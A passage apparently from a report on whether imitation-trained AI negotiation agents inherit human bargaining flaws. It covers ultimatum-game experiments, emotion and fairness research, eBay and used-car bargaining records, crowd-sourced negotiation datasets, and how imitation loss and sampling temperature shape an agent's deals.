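| Loss framing | Often fewer concessions and more breakdowns | Talk of losing or giving up something relative to a target |
| Self-serving views of fairness | Delay, higher costs, sometimes no deal | Each side cites only the facts and comparisons that favour it |
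| Agreement bias | A party signs a deal worse than none | Acceptance beyond the reservation value, if the record includes that value |
| Short look-ahead | The division differs from the one that foresight would give | Offers answer the last offer; nobody mentions later rounds |

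## How emotion and fairness change what people accept

Limited foresight explained only some of the generosity in the three-round bargaining game. Players offered slightly more to people than to robots, which suggests that feelings about fairness and giving offence also contributed.

A negotiator's own anger, pride or sympathy changes which deals they will accept, and the feelings they show change what the other side does. Either effect can cost them money even when they reason well. People turn down some deals on purpose, which matters for the inheritance argument because it attributes missed deals to bounded rationality.

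### The ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment on the ultimatum game in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. There are no later rounds to foresee, and the responder only has to compare the amount offered with zero.

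If both players care only about money, and the proposer knows it, the responder will take any positive amount and the proposer will offer the smallest coin. Güth and Kocher (2013) note in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any division can also be an equilibrium if the responder plans to refuse everything below a certain amount and the proposer believes it. To predict only the smallest offer, we must rule out threats that the responder would have no financial reason to carry out.

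Real responders do refuse low offers. In the 1982 experiment, 21 pairs divided sums of between 4 and 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half (Falk, *Bargaining experiments*). When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average refusal rate of 16.2%. Responders almost always accept offers of 40% or more, but they accept offers of about 20% only about half the time (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003, *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*).

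A proposer facing such responders can earn more by offering more. One who offers $2 out of $10 and succeeds half the time earns $4 on average, while one who offers $5 can count on nearly $5. Offering $4 is better still if responders accept it more than five times in six. If the standard is the best reply to an actual partner, a proposer who offers the smallest coin bargains badly, and so does software that makes such offers to people. Some proposers also have motives other than fear of refusal. When the responder cannot refuse, the most common offer drops to zero, but Falk notes that some proposers still give half.

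Larger sums change this less than one might expect. Oosterbeek and colleagues compared sums worth a tiny fraction of a country's annual income per head with sums worth 17.6% of it, and the share proposers offered fell by less than six percentage points. Responders refused less often when more was at stake, but in one American experiment with $100 to divide, some turned down offers as high as $30.

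What people regard as unfair varies more. In Falk's figures from small-scale societies, Machiguenga players in Peru offered 26% on average and refused only 1 of 21 offers. Hadza players from small camps in Tanzania offered about the same but refused 8 of 29, and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused 10 of 25, although the average offer there was 38%. It also matters how people get their roles. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles and proposers paid about twice as much as responders, hardly anyone offered an equal split, and offers clustered around a third.

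Refusing an offer can still cost responders money when they can make a counter-offer. Ochs and Roth (1989) ran 760 negotiations in which the money shrank after each refusal. Responders refused 16% of first offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for less than they had turned down. For example, a player who refuses $10 out of $30 and then proposes an even split of the remaining $12 is asking for $6, which is $4 less than the offer they refused.

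### Anger, or a wish to punish

Limits on attention and foresight explain missed swaps, but they cannot explain why people refuse $2, since it takes little of either to see that $2 is more than nothing. Güth and Kocher also reject carelessness as an explanation. Players might make mistakes more often when those mistakes cost them less, which would explain why they refuse low offers more often, but not why they refuse substantial offers so often.

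Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed that people refuse offers out of wounded pride. They found that responders' anger explained refusals better than their judgement that an offer was unfair. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) explains that a low offer can be insulting because it implies that the proposer thought the responder was likely to accept it.

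Sanfey and colleagues looked for signs of emotion by scanning the brains of 19 responders. Each received ten offers to share $10 from people whose photographs they saw, and ten identical offers from a computer. The researchers had fixed the "human" offers in advance. Participants refused $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made the offer. Unfair offers from people also increased activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to pain, disgust and anger, and participants with a stronger response there refused more often. The scans are only weak evidence of anger, because the same region responds to hunger and thirst, and the correlation of 0.45 with refusals is a rough estimate from 19 people. The difference between human and computer offers is stronger evidence, but it has two possible explanations. Participants may have refused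 because a person's offer insulted and angered them, or because they wanted to stop another person from profiting, and a computer can neither insult anyone nor enjoy the money it keeps.

A variant called the impunity game separates these explanations. If the responder refuses, only the responder loses their share, and the proposer still keeps theirs. A responder who wants to punish the proposer or even out the result therefore has no reason to refuse, but one acting on anger might refuse anyway.

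Studies conflict on how often people refuse unfair offers in the impunity game, where refusing can't hurt the proposer. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) found that 30–40% of responders refused in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the standard game. The impunity-game rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the refusal. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic et al., 2023) found refusal rates of only 6.5% in the impunity game and 33.3% in the standard game. Taken at face value, the refusal rate in the impunity game was about half the standard rate in the first study, but only about a fifth in the second.

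The later experiment controlled the offers better. Some of Yamagishi and colleagues' designs used predetermined offers, which may have made responders doubt that a real person would gain or lose. Buskens and colleagues had real proposers choose between a 50:50 and an 80:20 split without knowing which game the responder was playing, so unfair offers were equally common in both games. Responders reported more anger in the impunity game, where they refused less. Frowning, recorded by electrodes on some participants' faces, did not predict refusals either. But participants don't seem to have been very angry. Their highest average rating was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, given after 48 rounds, so the experiment is a weak test of what furious people do. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) suggests a mixture of motives, since some people refused even in private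 and more did when others could see it.

Anger may not be the most common reaction to an offer. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* (2022) used a neural network to classify what participants felt, and disappointment was the likeliest emotion for most offers. Anger was likeliest only when the proposer offered 5 cents out of a dollar. Most of these experiments also leave out the words people use in real quarrels. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*, sent 143 adults offers with messages attached, and the unfair offers came with insults such as "come on, loser!!!" Participants who were prone to anger refused more often. Irritability, the trait the researchers set out to test, made no such difference. Because the rudest messages came with the worst offers, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the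 effect was due to the wording.

### Anger and joint gains

Refusing an ultimatum destroys a fixed sum, but in a negotiation over several issues, anger can also keep the parties from finding a good deal. Allred, Mallozzi and colleagues (1997), in *The Influence of Anger and Compassion on Negotiation Performance*, found that negotiators who felt much anger and little compassion towards each other achieved smaller joint gains and were less willing to work together again. They also did not claim a larger share for themselves. Some of the association may run the other way, since a negotiation that is going badly can make people angry.

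A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 knows how much they are giving up, but an angry negotiator who stops asking about the other side's priorities doesn't know which swaps they have missed as a result. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists emotion among the human limitations that negotiating software might help to overcome, because emotional involvement makes it harder to process information rationally.

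### What a partner's anger does

Showing anger can help a negotiator. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2004) had participants bargain by computer and told them how their opponent felt. Participants conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. A second experiment traced the effect to what participants inferred about the opponent's limit. If a buyer writes that an asking price of $90 for a bicycle makes her angry, the seller may conclude that she can't pay much more than she has offered, and lower the price. If she seems delighted with $90, the seller has no reason to lower it. The effect disappeared when the opponent was already making large concessions, which are better evidence than anger of how much more the opponent can concede.

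Conceding to anger can therefore rest on a reasonable inference, much like giving some weight to an opening price. But a seller who concedes loses money when the anger is misleading, as when a buyer whose limit is $100 writes the same angry message as one whose limit is $85.

Later experiments found several conditions under which anger fails or backfires:

- **Its target.** Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that people conceded more when the opponent was angry about their offer, but less when the opponent was angry at them personally.
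- **Its sincerity.** In experiments by Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), people who faced an opponent faking anger demanded more, apparently because they trusted the opponent less.
- **Culture.** Adam, Shirako and Maddux (2010) found that European American participants made larger concessions to an angry opponent, while Asian and Asian American participants made smaller ones.
- **The partner's alternatives.** Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) found that anger could bring a responder worse offers when refusal would cost the proposer little, and that it tempted proposers to deceive the responder when they could.

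The same angry sentence can therefore win a concession in one conversation and lose it in another, for reasons that aren't in the sentence itself.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

How pleased people are with a deal depends on more than what they got. *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted* (Galinsky, Seiden et al., 2002) found that negotiators whose first offer was accepted immediately were less satisfied, and more likely to think about how they could have done better, than those who had to wait for an agreement.

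Suppose the seller of the bicycle asks for $95 and the buyer agrees immediately. The seller gets $35 of the $40 surplus, but she will probably wonder why she didn't ask for more. If the buyer had haggled her down to $80, she would have gotten only $20 but might have been content, believing she had gotten the best price available.

Her disappointment is reasonable, because an immediate yes is evidence that the buyer would have paid more, and he would have paid up to $5 more. But her disappointment reflects the gap between the deal and what she now believes was possible, and that belief depends on how the negotiation went. People can also be content with poor deals, as A and B may be with the near-even split of the books, hat and balls.

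Satisfaction may still matter in itself. An unhappy partner may not return, and some people would give up a few dollars for a friendly conversation. Zhan and colleagues describe research that treats satisfaction with the outcome and perceptions of the partner as subjective goals. This seems right, because a negotiator may want both in addition to a good price, so neither can be used to measure the price.

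### Mistakes and different goals

Someone who refuses an offer of 10% of the money loses that money, but the refusal is a mistake only if another choice would have served their goals better, given what they knew. If they value fairness enough to give up the money for it, refusing may be the right choice.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) gave one such goal a mathematical form in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. In a simplified version, a deal's value to a person who dislikes being behind is

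own payoff − *α* × (the other's payoff − own payoff)

whenever the other person gets more, and just the person's own payoff otherwise. The number *α* measures how much being behind hurts. (The full theory also includes a penalty for being ahead.) If *α* is 0.75, a responder values $3 out of $10 at 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, the same as no deal, and so refuses anything lower. An offer of $1 is worth −5 to this responder, who does better by refusing it.

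The same preference changes the negotiation over two books, one hat and three balls. Suppose that both parties have an *α* of 0.75 and know each other's points:

| Deal (points to A, points to B) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, 6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 6, 7 | 5.25 | 7 |
| 4, 8 | 1 | 8 |

B now prefers the near-even split to the 8–6 deal, so turning down the swap of a book for two balls would not be a mistake. But both parties still prefer 6–7 to 5–5, so a dislike of inequality doesn't excuse settling for 5–5. It is an even weaker excuse when neither party can see the other's points. If B believed the pie was fixed, B would think the 8–6 deal gave A only 4 points and would have no inequality to object to.

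This formula cannot explain refusals in the impunity game. A responder who refuses $2 there loses the $2 and ends up $8 behind the proposer instead of $6. Yamagishi and colleagues favour the economist Robert Frank's argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions serve as a commitment device. A calm responder may threaten to refuse a low offer, but once the offer is made, accepting it pays better, and a proposer who understands this will ignore the threat. Someone whose anger overrides the calculation will carry out the threat, and proposers who know this will offer more.

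A responder with a temper can earn more than one who accepts every offer, even though each angry refusal loses money. Suppose proposers offer $4 out of $10 to responders they know have a temper and $1 to everyone else. A responder who always accepts earns $1 per game. One who angrily refuses $1 earns $4 from proposers who know about the temper and nothing from the rest, so the temper earns more on average if more than a quarter of proposers know about it.

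The evidence for this argument depends largely on which impunity experiment one trusts. If anger commits people to refuse whatever the consequences, they should often refuse in the impunity game, as they did for Yamagishi and colleagues but seldom did for Buskens and colleagues. Deliberate reputation-building cannot explain the refusals in the later experiment's standard game either, because partners were anonymous and proposers learned only their total earnings at the end. Those refusals may express a preference for punishing unfair behaviour, or a habit that is useful in ordinary life and that people bring into the laboratory.

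One way to tell a mistake from a goal is to explain the situation and see whether the behaviour continues. In the three-round game, participants stopped making high offers to robots once they had learned backward induction, so those offers were probably a mistake. Raiffa's idea of looking for a better deal after signing is a similar test. If B sees the 8–6 deal and still prefers 5–5, B's choice was not an oversight.

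The two often mix. A plaintiff may care sincerely about a fair settlement and still misjudge what is fair, because people's views of fairness lean towards their own side. Mood is another complication. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026), a review of the research, reports that people in a positive mood are more inclined to accept unfair offers and people in a negative mood are less inclined to. If a responder refuses an offer because of a passing bad mood, it is hard to see what lasting goal the refusal serves.

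A transcript seldom shows whether a person refused an offer because they had miscounted, were in a bad mood or objected on principle. Supervised learning makes refusal more probable in similar conversations in all three cases because, as Zhan and colleagues put it, it aims only to mimic average human behaviour. An agent trained this way may therefore refuse a 20% offer that its client would gladly have taken. If its developer then trains it to care only about money, it may accept 20% even when the client would rather have walked away.

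## What records of human bargaining contain

The second step of the inheritance argument is that records of human negotiation preserve the behaviour behind people's poor deals. Developers can draw on two main kinds of record. Markets produce records of bargaining over real goods and real money, but these usually contain only the prices offered and the replies. Researchers have also paid people to negotiate in writing. That yields whole conversations, though about goods the participants neither owned nor needed. (Players of strategy games such as Diplomacy leave a third kind.)

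### Price offers on eBay

On eBay's Best Offer platform, a seller posts a price and invites buyers to propose a lower one. The seller can accept, decline or counter, and the buyer can then do the same. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied such listings on the American site from mid-2012 to mid-2013. At the time, each side could make three offers besides the listing price, and every offer lapsed after 48 hours. The data cover 88.4 million listings priced up to $1,000, and buyers made offers on 25.4 million of them. eBay allowed the researchers to publish the records without names.

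These negotiations are short. The average listing price is $95, and the average first offer is 61% of the listing price. Sellers accept 33% of first offers, counter 27% and decline 40%. About 45% of negotiations end in a sale, at 73% of the listing price on average. Buyers differ a good deal from one another, and the buyer's identity predicts whether the parties will agree better than the seller's identity or the product does. A model that imitates the whole record therefore learns from a mixture of quite different bargainers.

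Throughout the record, people often propose a price halfway between their own last offer and the other side's. Backus and colleagues found that the other side accepts such offers more often than some offers that would give it more money. Proposing the midpoint is therefore sensible when the other side likes midpoints, but the midpoint has no particular connection to the parties' reservation values. Suppose the bicycle seller, whose limit is $60, opens at $120, and the buyer, whose limit is $100, opens at $70. The midpoint, $95, gives the seller $35 of the $40 surplus. A model that learned this habit would be easy to exploit with an extreme opening offer.

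The public record shows whether a message came with an offer, but not the text of the message. This is a gap because the wording seems to matter. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) studied the introduction of messages to eBay bargaining and found patterns consistent with earlier work, in which explaining one's costs is effective and gushing can backfire. Timing may carry information too. ChannelX (2025) describes research led by Miruna Cotet, whose team hypothesised that a seller who takes a long time to reject an offer reveals that it was nearly good enough. An agent trained only on the words of a negotiation would not have this information.

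### When a failed negotiation is a loss

More than half of the eBay negotiations end without a sale, but not all of these are mistakes, since in some of them no price would have suited both sides. The record doesn't show how much either party valued the item, so it is difficult to tell whether a particular negotiation missed a deal that would have benefited both sides, as Larsen points out in *The losses from failed negotiations*.

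Across many negotiations, economists can still estimate how often talks fail even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A buyer who accepts a price of $80 must value the item at $80 or more, and a seller who accepts it must value the item at $80 or less. By combining many such inequalities with mild assumptions, such as that people who value an item more tend to offer more for it, researchers can put limits on how the values are distributed. In an early draft by Freyberger and Larsen (2023), buyers and sellers of a popular mobile phone agreed in 26.6% of negotiations, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 46.5%. They therefore missed at least 43% of the trades worth making (1 − 26.6/46.5). The published version, *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025), puts the figure for the median product at 37%.

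The 37% loss on eBay is weaker evidence of human failure than it seems, because private information alone could easily cause a loss that large. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, perfectly rational traders missed 44% of the worthwhile trades. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since values on eBay are spread differently than in that example.

Training an agent only on experienced users could teach it to miss more trades. Experienced eBay bargainers get better prices, but Freyberger and Larsen found in their draft that the minimum share of missed trades was higher when buyers had more experience and when sellers had more reviews. Perhaps skilled bargainers lose more deals because they hold out for better prices.

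### Used cars, and what private information costs

Finding out how much of the loss is due to private information requires knowing what the best possible rules would have achieved. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, worked this out for American wholesale car auctions, using about 265,000 attempts to sell a car between 2007 and 2010. The buyers are used-car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Both sides bargain professionally, and a typical car sells for several thousand dollars.

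The seller sets a secret minimum price, and dealers then bid for the car. If the highest bid is below the minimum, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller. The auction house usually phones each side in turn, and each can accept, walk away or name a new price. Researchers can learn from the bids how buyers value cars. Sellers' replies to the highest bid put limits on how much the sellers value their cars, as acceptances do on eBay.

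Larsen then compared three amounts: the gains if every worthwhile trade took place, the gains under the best rules that private information permits, and the gains that the dealers achieved. The first two differed by only about $9 to $59 per negotiation. The dealers' gains fell short of the second amount by $377 to $1,123 for cars sold by dealers, and by $223 to $834 for cars sold by institutions. These ranges are wide because the data only put limits on sellers' values. The parties lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains. About 35% of negotiations failed, and in more than half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

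Private information therefore explains little of the loss here, although it could have explained much of it. Bounded rationality is an obvious possible explanation for the rest, but not the only one. Larsen notes that taking turns to make offers may itself be an inefficient way to bargain, or that the dealers may have settled into a bad equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is a sensible response to the other's. The theoretical ideal also requires everyone to know how values are distributed and to follow rules that might be too complicated to use in practice. The loss beyond private information is therefore best read as an upper limit on the money lost to human error in this market. Still, even professionals bargaining over high stakes miss out on a good deal of the money they could have gained from trade.

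As training data, the car records have much the same weakness as eBay's, since they contain prices and decisions but no conversation. NBER, the American economic research organisation, distributes them with personal details removed. They also contain few decisions, and in the dealers' sample three quarters of the attempts ended with the seller's first response to the highest bid. Only one pair lasted ten periods, and they agreed on a price $2,600 above their starting bid.

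### Comparing people with a trained agent

The estimates for eBay and used cars measure the combined losses of buyer and seller. *The Science of the Deal* (Green and Plunkett, 2022) uses the eBay record to measure how much better one party could have done against the people it actually faced, with the best reply to a particular partner as the standard.

Green and Plunkett (2023) could not let an untrained agent make millions of offers to real eBay users. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, they first trained a neural network on eBay data to predict when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers respond. They then used this network as the simulated partner for a second model, trained by reinforcement learning over millions of negotiations.

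The resulting agent outperformed people in both roles. As a buyer, it made lower opening offers, bargained for longer, and bought more items at lower prices. As a seller, it sold more items at higher prices, largely because it treated a buyer's offer as evidence of what the buyer would pay, and human sellers ignore much of this evidence. The agent refused most first offers, especially generous ones. Someone who offers $90 for an item listed at $100 is probably willing to pay $100, and human buyers often paid the full price after the agent refused their first offer.

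Suppose a seller who refuses the $90 will either get the full $100 from this buyer or have to wait for another buyer, which is worth $70 to her. Refusing is better on average if her chance of getting the $100 is above two thirds, since 100 × 2/3 + 70 × 1/3 = 90. A human seller who accepts immediately hasn't done this calculation or doesn't know the probability. The agent learned from experience which offers to refuse.

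The agent's results show what a bargainer could have earned from the same kind of partner, so comparing them with human results measures how far people fell short. This measure depends on how closely the simulated partner resembles real people. Green and Plunkett say the match may be imperfect, and that the missing message texts make this worse. If friendly messages win acceptances and rude ones provoke refusals, a simulator without access to the messages will seem to accept and refuse the same offer at random. It also could not learn how a seller reacts to an offer of $0, because people never make one. The researchers dealt with this by restricting the agent to offers common in the data.

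People may also have been trying to save time. A person selling a $30 jacket may prefer to take $27 and have the evening free, while the agent loses nothing by bargaining for longer. Backus and colleagues found that sellers of very cheap items who receive an offer tend to accept it immediately, as one would expect if each round of haggling takes the same time and trouble whatever the price. Part of the gap between people and the agent may therefore come from people using their effort sensibly. When the agent gets a higher price for an item that would have sold anyway, the extra money comes from the buyer, so only additional sales can increase the total gains. If many sellers copied the agent's tactics, buyers would presumably stop making generous first offers.

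### Three collections of conversations

An agent that negotiates in words needs records of people talking. Three collections have become standard, and their participants came through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Lewis and colleagues built the first, DealOrNoDeal, around the division of books, hats and balls. It contains 5,808 dialogues, and each comes with both parties' point values. Participants earned 15 cents per dialogue and a further 5 cents for a maximal score. They wrote very little: an average dialogue has 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words in total. In 80.1% of dialogues both parties entered the same deal at the end, and 76.9% of those deals were Pareto-optimal. Multiplying these figures shows how all the dialogues came out:

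| Outcome | Share of dialogues |
|---|---|
| A Pareto-optimal deal | 61.6% |
| A deal that could have been better for one party at no cost to the other | 18.5% |
| No agreement | 19.9% |

Nearly two in five dialogues therefore wasted points. Some of the failures to agree were probably misunderstandings, since both parties got nothing if they entered different versions of the deal. On the other hand, a Pareto-optimal share of 76.9% is less impressive when compared with chance. In the example of two books, one hat and three balls, 10 of the 24 possible divisions are Pareto-optimal, so a pair who divided the items at random would choose one of them 42% of the time.

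To get richer conversations, He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built CraigslistBargain from 1,402 real advertisements for goods such as cars, furniture and phones. Participants worked in pairs, as buyer and seller. Both saw the advertised price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The 6,682 dialogues are about three times as long as those in DealOrNoDeal and include flattery of the goods, appeals to sympathy and offers of free delivery. The paper does not report participants' pay or how many of these dialogues ended in a sale. When the researchers later had new pairs of people do the task, 91% reached a deal.

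CaSiNo is the most deliberate attempt to collect dialogues in which people negotiate well. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) worried, as in the inheritance argument, that the average person negotiates badly, which can harm the dialogues and any system trained on them. They therefore showed each participant a video recommending that they open high, discuss preferences, express emotion appropriately and give reasons. Pairs then played campsite neighbours who had to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant was randomly assigned an order of preference for the three items, which made a package worth 5, 4 or 3 points. Participants earned $2 for about 20 minutes, plus 8.33 cents per point. Either could walk away, which gave both the equivalent of 5 points, but this happened in only 36 of the 1,030 dialogues.

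One of the published conversations shows how well bargaining can go. The first camper wants water most, then food, then firewood. The second wants food most, then firewood, then water. The first immediately asks about preferences and mentions having little use for a fire. They agree that the first camper takes all the water and one food package, worth 19 points, and the second takes everything else, worth 22. No other division would give one of them more without giving the other less. If each camper's reservation value is the 5 points for walking away, this is also the Nash solution among all 64 ways of dividing the packages. The total of 41 is one point below the maximum, which would have required a split of 15 to 27.

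Chawla and colleagues chose that example for display, so it doesn't show what the average dialogue is like. Across the corpus, pairs earned more joint points when their preferences left more room for trades (a correlation of 0.425), so people found at least some of the available trades. In 396 dialogues that the researchers labelled by hand, negotiators wrote 964 messages arguing for their own needs but only 377 asking what the other side wanted. That is less than one question per dialogue, even though participants had watched a video that recommended discussing preferences. Asking was also not clearly related to higher joint points. Negotiators may have learned enough from the other side's pleas, since someone who insists on needing firewood has revealed a preference.

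CaSiNo also records how people felt. Participants could add symbols for happiness, sadness, anger and surprise to their messages, and afterwards they rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.376 with the participant's own points and 0.702 with liking the opponent. Some people were content with a poor result because they thought their opponent's reasons were good. An agent trained to maximise these ratings might learn to be pleasant before it learned to negotiate well.

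### Calculating the distance from the best deal

Anyone with the DealOrNoDeal or CaSiNo data can list every possible division, work out what each was worth to both parties and see how far the actual deal fell short, because the researchers assigned the values and recorded them. Without both parties' values, a reader can't tell from the dialogue whether walking away was a mistake or a wise decision. Suppose talks over the bicycle break down with the seller asking $85 and the buyer offering $75. If the seller would have accepted $60 and the buyer would have paid $100, they lost a surplus of $40. If the dealer had offered the seller $82 and the buyer could get an equivalent bicycle for $78, no price would have suited both and they were right to stop.

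CraigslistBargain also has this problem, though it is slightly less obvious because buyers are given a target price. The target is what a buyer hopes to pay, and the data don't specify the most a buyer should pay or the least a seller should accept. In one dialogue, a television is advertised at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer and seller settle on $225, and the seller agrees to deliver it. Without knowing the buyer's maximum, we can't tell whether $225 was better for the buyer than no deal.

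To score such outcomes, He and colleagues gave the buyer 1 point at the target price, the seller 1 point at the advertised price, and each zero at the midpoint, which is $233.50 here. At $225 the buyer gets about 0.2 points and the seller about −0.2. The scores always sum to zero, so every sale is Pareto-optimal by definition, and the measure can only show who won. It also leaves out the delivery. If collecting the television would have been more trouble for the buyer than driving it over was for the seller, the delivery was the part of the deal that created value.

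| Record | Conversation included | Share ending in agreement | Distance from the best deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | No | 45% | Only estimates across many negotiations |
| Used cars | No | About 65% once bargaining begins | Only estimates across many negotiations |
| DealOrNoDeal | Yes | 80.1% | Exact for each dialogue |
| CraigslistBargain | Yes | Not reported; 91% among later human pairs | Cannot be calculated |
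| CaSiNo | Yes | About 97% | Exact for each dialogue |

Nobody can identify individual mistakes in the records with the highest stakes, and the records that allow an exact answer come from people playing for small amounts of money.

### Three reasons for poor deals in a corpus

In a hypothetical DealOrNoDeal transcript, two people exchange four short messages and settle on 5 points each, although a deal worth 8 points to one and 6 to the other was available. They may have believed that one person could gain only if the other lost. They may have known that a better deal was likely but not cared enough to look for it. Or the pair may be unusual, and appear in the data only because the collectors discarded other kinds of conversation. A model that imitates the transcript learns the same behaviour in each case, but a developer who wants better data would need a different fix for each.

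If the cause is bounded rationality, collecting more dialogues from similar people will repeat the problem. The developer has to change how the negotiators think, for instance by teaching them, as Chawla and colleagues did with the CaSiNo video, or find better negotiators, or add training that rewards the agent for good deals. Nobody knows how much the video helped, because every participant watched it.

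Crowd work adds a separate problem of weak incentives. The DealOrNoDeal instructions told people to try hard for points, but the pay gave them little reason to. A worker earned 30 cents for two hasty dialogues and 20 cents for one perfect dialogue. If a "maximal" score meant all 10 points, moving from 5–5 to 8–6 would not have raised either person's pay. A worker who took the first tolerable offer and moved on to the next task was making good use of the time, and would perhaps bargain quite differently over a car. The participants were also strangers who did not expect to meet again, so they had little reason to protect a relationship or a reputation.

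The remedy here is to pay participants for each point, give them enough time, and have the same people meet repeatedly. CaSiNo already paid a bonus for points, and 3 more points earned a participant 25 cents. Higher stakes do seem to change how people bargain. On eBay, buyers and sellers haggle more over expensive items, and Backus and colleagues warn that findings from low-stakes experiments may not carry over to larger transactions. But better pay would not remove every shortfall, as the car dealers show.

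Selection distorts a corpus even when everyone in it negotiated sensibly. Walking away is the clearest example. In DealOrNoDeal, participants could leave without a deal only after 10 turns, and the average dialogue lasted 6.6. In CaSiNo, almost any reasonable division was worth more than the 5 points for leaving. Chawla and colleagues also removed low-effort dialogues and those in which someone disconnected. This is ordinary data cleaning, but a person who disconnected mid-argument may have been walking out in anger, and the cleaned corpus omits such exits.

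An agent trained on such data sees hardly any examples of a justified refusal, so it may learn that negotiations end in agreement whatever the terms. Justified refusals are more common in real markets. Larsen estimates that no price would have suited both sides in a bit less than half of the failed car negotiations. Smarter or better-paid participants could not have supplied the missing examples, because the tasks gave them almost no good reason to refuse. The designers would have to include pairs whose reservation values leave no zone of possible agreement, and keep the conversations that fail.

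Market records also have gaps. Almost 80% of the eBay listings received no offer and did not sell, and the data do not show who looked at the price and left. A model trained on the offers learns how people bargain once they choose to, but little about when they decide it isn't worth the trouble.

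## How imitation passes human departures on to an agent

The third step of the inheritance argument is that imitation learning leads a model to reproduce the behaviour in its data, whether or not that behaviour led to a good deal. This follows from the mathematics of training if the model copies its data faithfully. But developers can run a trained model in ways that depart from faithful copying, and the effect then depends on whether the people in the data made the same mistakes or different ones.

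### What the training objective rewards

A negotiating model takes a situation *x*, which consists of its own point values and everything both sides have said so far, and assigns a probability *p*(*y* | *x*) to each possible next move *y*. Imitation learning adjusts the model to minimise the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every move that people made in the transcripts. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, used this objective for the negotiation over books, hats and balls, with a second term of the same form for the final division. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person did next. The points that the person went on to earn don't appear in it.

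Suppose that in one situation people choose move *y* with frequency *q*(*y*). The average loss there is −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*), which splits into two parts:

−Σ *q*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) + Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore makes each move exactly as often as people do.

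Suppose that, with a pool of two books, one hat and three balls, 70% of transcripts end in a 5–5 split and 30% in the 8–6 deal. If we treat the choice as a single move, a model that gives these deals probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that chose the 8–6 deal 90% of the time would earn more points, but its loss would be 1.64, so training would raise the probability it gives to 5–5.

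The faithful model earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2 joint points on average, which is more than most pairs in the data earned but less than the best pairs did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Transcendence* for a model with unlimited data whose teachers all contribute equally in every situation. Under these conditions, the model's choices are an average of its teachers' choices, so its expected score is an average of their scores and cannot exceed the best one.

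### Four agents from the same transcripts

Developers often make a trained model favour its more likely moves by lowering a setting called the temperature. A common method raises each move's probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves with the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always makes the most likely move.

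| Agent | Share of 5–5 deals | Share of 8–6 deals | Average joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples faithfully | 70% | 30% | 11.2 |
| Samples at a temperature of 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 10.6 |
| Always takes the commonest course | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Trained only on the best deals | 0% | 100% | 14 |

These figures assume that the partner behaves as people did in the transcripts. Lowering the temperature makes this agent worse because the most common course in the transcripts is the poor one. If 60% of the transcripts had ended at 8–6, the same change would have raised its score to 14.

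Training only on the best deals works here because 30% of the transcripts contain the trade of a book for two balls. If every pair had settled for 5–5, even the best transcripts would lack the trade, and a developer would have to get it from another source.

Reinforcement learning rewards points directly. But as Kwon and colleagues point out, developers usually train the simulated partner by imitation, so human biases can still reach the agent through the partner. If the partner has learned from people who accept 5–5 deals and distrust unusual swaps, an agent that practises against it will seldom gain points by proposing such swaps.

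### Mistakes that people did not make

In practice, a model imitates people imperfectly, and its mistakes can lead to situations that its training data do not cover. Suppose it proposes a division of four balls when there are only three. Its partner replies in confusion, and the model has few examples of how to continue because people rarely made such proposals. It may then make a second mistake, which takes the conversation even further from the transcripts.

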